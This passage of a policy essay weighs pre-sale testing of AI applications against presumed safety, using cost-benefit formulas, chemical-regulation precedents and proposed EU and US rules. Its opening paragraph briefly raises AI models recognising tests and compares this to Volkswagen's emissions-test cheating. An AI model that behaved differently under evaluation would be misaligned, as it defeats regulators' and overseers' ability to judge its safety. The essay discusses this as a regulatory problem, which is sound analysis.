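An AI model can identify a situation as a possible test without changing its behavior. Products that perform differently under test are also not entirely new. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, which engineers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. Chemical regulators have never had to allow for this, because a molecule cannot change its behavior in response to being tested. Anthropic's report also covers only one general model and does not show that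 a fitness chatbot would hide bad advice about knees.

Regulators who presume a hiring or tenant-screening tool safe forgo a test at least as informative as most tests REACH requires, but the tests for a general chatbot are less informative. This weakens the case for testing every chatbot before sale, but it also makes a wrong presumption of safety harder to overturn, because an authority that suspects a chatbot is dangerous has no agreed test to prove it.

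## When testing first is worth its cost, and rules that lie in between

Whether a test is worth running before a product goes on sale depends on how good the test is, how likely the product is to do harm, how long the harm would stay hidden, and what people lose while they wait for the result.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a company has built an AI application and nobody knows whether it is harmful. If it goes on sale untested and is harmful, people suffer until someone notices. A test might prevent that, but it costs money, delays a product that is probably fine, and now and then fails a harmless one. On average, testing first is cheaper than presuming safety when

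p × s × h × T > c + D + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the harm that testing prevents on average, and the right side is what testing costs on average.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the product is harmful | 1% |
| s | Chance that the test catches a harmful product | 70% |
| h | Harm that a harmful product does in a year | €3 million |
| T | Years until someone notices the harm without a test | 10 |
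| c | Cost of the test | €50,000 |
| D | Benefit lost to the delay | €50,000 |
| f | Chance that the test fails a harmless product | 5% |
| B | Benefit lost when that happens | €1 million |

Nobody has measured these values for a real application. If they are right, the test prevents €210,000 of harm and costs €149,500, so it is worth doing. It is no longer worth its cost if someone would otherwise notice the harm within about seven years. If someone would notice after two years, the test prevents only €42,000 of harm, and presuming the product safe is much cheaper.

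Among 1,000 such products, ten would be harmful. The test would catch seven of them and block about 50 harmless ones. A regulator could be right to accept that trade if the harm would otherwise stay hidden for ten years, but the makers of the harmless products would have good reason to complain.

The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Testing pays if the harm would stay hidden for more than |
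|---|---|
| None | 7.1 years |
| 3% of products are harmful, not 1% | 2.4 years |
| The test catches 35% of harmful products, not 70% | 14.2 years |
| The test never fails a harmless product | 4.8 years |
| The delay costs €250,000, not €50,000 | 16.6 years |

A small change in the share of products that are harmful can change whether testing first is worth its cost, and that share is what regulators know least about when they presume products are safe. The time it takes to discover harm also varies widely. Going by the public record, it took decades for PFOA and less than three years for companion chatbots.

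The formula understates the value of testing first. It treats harm as ending when someone notices it, which was not true of asbestos, so T should run until the harm stops. It also leaves out what a test on one product reveals about similar ones, and the care that a company may take because it expects a test. But the formula understates the drawbacks of testing too, because a small company that can't afford the test may never launch its product, which is worse for the public than a delay.

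It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Saving a million people a euro each with a fitness chatbot does not compensate a user who had a heart attack because the chatbot pushed them too hard. Finally, it assumes the product is beneficial. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulators should ask for evidence that an AI product is both safe and effective, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. The public loses very little when a regulator blocks a harmless product that does nothing useful.

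### What compliance might cost

For AI, only the cost of testing has been seriously estimated, and the estimates are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. The supporting study also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to run it.

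Opponents of the Act used the larger figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in 2021 that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, roughly the highest set-up cost plus one year's running cost. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

The low and high figures can both be right, for different companies. At €14,500, the top of the Commission's range for a single system, testing in the example is worth its cost if the harm would stay hidden for more than 5.4 years. At €330,000, the threshold rises to about 20 years. But a quality management system serves all of a company's products, so a company with ten products would pay €33,000 for each, and the threshold would fall to 6.3 years. Such fixed costs are therefore a much heavier burden on a start-up with one product than on a large company.

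Nobody can check these forecasts against experience yet, because the duties for Annex III systems don't start until December 2027. The Commission's forecast for REACH turned out too low. The AI estimates cover the full set of high-risk duties, and an unlisted application might need only a fraction of that work.

### Whether waiting teaches anyone anything

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of the same choice for AI as a whole. In the model, an economy can move sector by sector from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, called a disaster, and a sector that has switched may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence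 grows.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of one only from 20% to about 8%.

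These results depend on the potential damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a sector whose damage would be smaller than its output should always adopt the technology eventually, and sooner if the technology improves faster. Most unlisted applications probably meet this condition.

They also find that companies adopt new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the other sectors use it freely. They present this as support for the AI Act's high-risk approach, and add that regulators should update such rules as they learn. The remedy works only if regulators already have some idea which sectors are the most dangerous.

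Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If harm shows up only in real use, people learn nothing about it by waiting, and a wider launch reveals it sooner.

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 a year, its harm would be 5 a year, and there is a 30% chance that it is harmful. In the first year, the expected harm of 1.5 exceeds the benefit by 0.5. But a year of full use would show whether the product is harmful, and the regulator could then keep it or withdraw it. The 70% chance of another year's benefit is worth 0.63 after discounting next year's benefit by a tenth, so launching has an expected net benefit of 0.13 over the two years. Under these assumptions, the expected net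 benefit stays positive up to about a 32% chance of harm. The manuscript's printed formula would give a limit of 46%, because it has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus.

If a product can't be withdrawn after launch, someone who expects it to be safe should launch it more slowly than they otherwise would, and someone who doubts its safety may still want a small launch to learn more.

Gans's argument depends on someone learning of the harm. That took decades with PFOA, and it may never happen with a biased tenant-screening tool. So the case for launching first is weak without good arrangements for finding and reporting harm.

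Gans also argues that testing before launch works well where laboratory results carry over to real use, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product, as pupils may do with a chatbot that writes essays. By this reasoning, testing before launch probably suits a CV-ranking tool better than a companion chatbot. For uncertain cases, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

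### A lighter test

The full test in the example isn't worth its cost if harm would surface within two years, but a lighter one might be. Suppose a company must answer a short list of questions and run a few standard checks, at a cost of €5,000 and with no delay to the launch. The checks catch only 30% of harmful products and wrongly stop 1% of harmless ones. If harm would surface within two years, they prevent €18,000 of harm on average and cost €14,900, including the losses from wrongly stopped products. A check like this can be worth requiring even though it misses 70% of harmful products and so can't prove that a product is safe. Several rules between "no data" and "approval first" rely on cheap evidence of this kind, and others try to shorten the time that harm stays hidden.

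### A register of every application

The least burdensome rule would have every provider submit a short form giving the product's name, maker, purpose, number of users and underlying model. McKernon and colleagues propose a register only for the most capable models, but China already has a broader one. Since March 2022, companies there have had ten working days from launch to file details of any recommendation algorithm that can shape public opinion, including its field of use and a self-assessment. Chinese regulators also want to control what people read online, but Europeans might adopt a similar scheme without that aim.

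Listing chemicals in the TSCA Inventory did not lead EPA to review them. A register of AI applications could likewise end up with hundreds of thousands of entries that no one reads. It would also require the same form for an app that one person builds in an afternoon as for a product with millions of users.

REACH partly eases the worry about numbers, since its pre-registration stage took in more than two million short notices. An AI register could also set a minimum size, like REACH's one-tonne threshold, and leave out applications with fewer than, say, 10,000 users. The register would be useful mainly when something went wrong. If an update to a widely used model made it encourage self-harm, an authority would currently have to guess which products ran on that model. With a register, it could look them up and contact their makers the same day.

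### Duties that grow with the number of users

REACH requires more data as a company's tonnage rises. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks they create for society. A similar rule for AI applications might require a provider to file a form at 10,000 users, run basic tests at a million and pay for an independent check at ten million.

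The formula gives a reason to doubt this plan. Suppose the product in the example has a million users, and that harm, lost benefits and losses from delay all grow in proportion to users. If harm would stay hidden for ten years, the full test is worth doing above about 450,000 users. If harm would surface within two years, the test isn't worth doing at any size, because more users spread its fixed cost but also increase the losses from delays and false alarms.

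That objection is much weaker if the company keeps selling during the test and a failed test leads to further review rather than withdrawal. If there is no delay and wrongly blocked products fall to 1%, the test is worthwhile above about 1.6 million users, even when harm would surface within two years. This estimate leaves out harm done during the test, so it applies best to quick tests.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a more general reason for tying rules to scale. In their model, a company learns about a technology's dangers both by using it more and by waiting, and it can't scale back later. The regulator caps how far the company may expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. This gives the best result the regulator can guarantee in the worst case, even if the company knows more than the regulator and suffers less from the harm or gains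 more from success than society does.

The regulator sets the ceiling where it would choose to stop based on its own information. A company that stays below it gives up some immediate gains to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too. If the technology space is finite, the moving ceiling is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The model concerns a whole technology, though, and assumes the regulator can see how widely a company has spread it. Nobody has that information for unlisted applications, so the regulator would first need a register of them.

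User numbers are as rough a guide to danger as tonnage. A tenant-screening tool might have 200 landlords as customers and reject 50,000 people. Counting everyone the tool affects would deal with that case. Company size is easier to check, and the original FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, scales its duties by company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a start-up with 30 employees can have ten million users within months.

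### Exemptions that run out

An unlisted application could keep its exemption for three years, after which its provider would have to submit a basic file or stop selling it. By then the provider would have revenue, and real use would have produced evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's date-limited ban does the reverse, starting with a restriction and then lifting it.

The best chemical precedent is REACH's series of deadlines for substances that were already on the market. The AI Act sets a similar deadline for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities.

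Temporary exemptions are often extended. The EU's 2009 pesticide law limits approvals of new active substances to ten years, so that officials must reassess them. The approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the scientific review was late, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. The Digital Omnibus similarly delayed the requirements for high-risk AI when the standards were not ready.

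Pesticide approvals run late because meeting the deadline depends on officials finishing their review. Companies could meet REACH's deadlines by sending a complete file, which made them easier to keep, although weak files were accepted. An AI exemption should therefore end at its deadline unless the provider has filed its evidence, whether or not an authority has had time to read it.

### A duty to report harm

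In this example, a reporting duty could prevent more harm than a test. An untested product causes an average of €300,000 of harm over ten years. If reports led someone to notice the harm after two years, the average would fall to €60,000, a saving of €240,000, compared with €210,000 for the test. Adding the test would then save only another €42,000, so the test wouldn't be worth its cost.

Several American proposals include reporting, but only for the most advanced models. The SAFE AI Act would require it of the leading developers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The EU could extend its own reporting duty by applying Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers serious incidents, to all providers.

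Companies could avoid such a duty by not looking for harm or by judging it minor, as they could under section 8(e) of TSCA. The €240,000 saving depends on harm reaching someone who will report it.

American drug regulation deals with part of this problem by using sources other than manufacturers. According to the AI Now Institute, the FDA also receives reports from doctors and insurers and searches electronic health records for signs that a drug is hurting patients. AI Now asks whether regulators could find an equivalent for AI but doesn't offer one. Records do exist for tools that make decisions about people, and a regulator could require providers to keep a sample of decisions and compare error rates between groups once a year. For chatbots, it could require providers to keep complaints and let schools, doctors and families report directly to the authority. Neither measure would catch everything,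 but providers would no longer be the only ones deciding what to report.

### Approval before sale

Approval is the strictest of these rules because the maker must produce the evidence and also carries the burden of proof. EPA's review of new chemicals since 2016 is nearly as strict, although it doesn't require a minimum set of tests.

AI Now thinks a regulator has the most power just before a product is sold, because the company wants approval that only the regulator can give. After sale, the FDA can still order or request remedies, but its record is much weaker. AI Now does not take a position on whether the United States needs a new agency for AI. It thinks FDA-style rules fit finished applications best, since a regulator can test a product for a known use. A base model has too many possible uses for anyone to show in advance that it is safe and effective for all of them.

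Some writers want approval for models anyway. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written extensively on the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as required experiments plus a licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit the most advanced AI poorly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms, and responsibility is spread over many companies. They recommend learning from lighter rules and improving the tests first, though people often cite them as advocates of approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to consider approval seriously, but it lists preparations they should make before applying it to frontier models.

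By late 2026 approval had reached Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.
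- The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Representative Celeste Maloy, the one Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said that companies building the most powerful systems should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, which is an argument for moving the burden of producing evidence to them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier Senate draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three later bills overrides stronger state laws.

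The bills' main limit here is that they regulate models, not most of the products that smaller companies build on them. In a coalition letter, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also treats models and products differently. It asks the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI, but mentions extra rules on children's chatbots only as a further measure that deserves attention.

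Critics object to approval requirements mainly because they cause delay. The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". EPA's slow reviews of new chemicals since 2016 partly support this objection. In the example, raising the cost of delay from €50,000 to €250,000 raises the threshold from seven years to almost 17.

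Supporters of testing first can reply that approval already works for some AI products. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 AI medical devices by May 2024. Those devices have defined uses and can do serious harm, and doctors can check their results against a correct diagnosis. The argument extends to hiring tools but not to millions of small applications, for which the burden of waiting for approval would probably outweigh the harm prevented.

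### A duty to justify

A company might also have to show that its system is lawful before using it, whether or not a particular test exists. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposes a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models, under which the developer would have to show that the system is not unfair, discriminatory or inaccurate. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) develops the idea into a licensing system.

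The closest chemical precedent is authorisation under REACH, but applications to use chromium(VI) overloaded that system. Written justifications can also be hard to check, as German officials found with REACH dossiers that offered an argument instead of a test.

Malgieri and Pasquale accept that a duty to justify may look unworkable now that companies of every size use AI. They would apply it first to the largest firms' most troubling practices and extend it to smaller firms gradually, if at all. That would limit the number of justifications, but it wouldn't prevent weak ones. To do that, the law would have to specify the evidence required. For example, it could make the provider of a tenant-screening tool publish how often the tool wrongly rejects applicants from each ethnic group and explain any difference. A rejected applicant could then use those figures to make a case.
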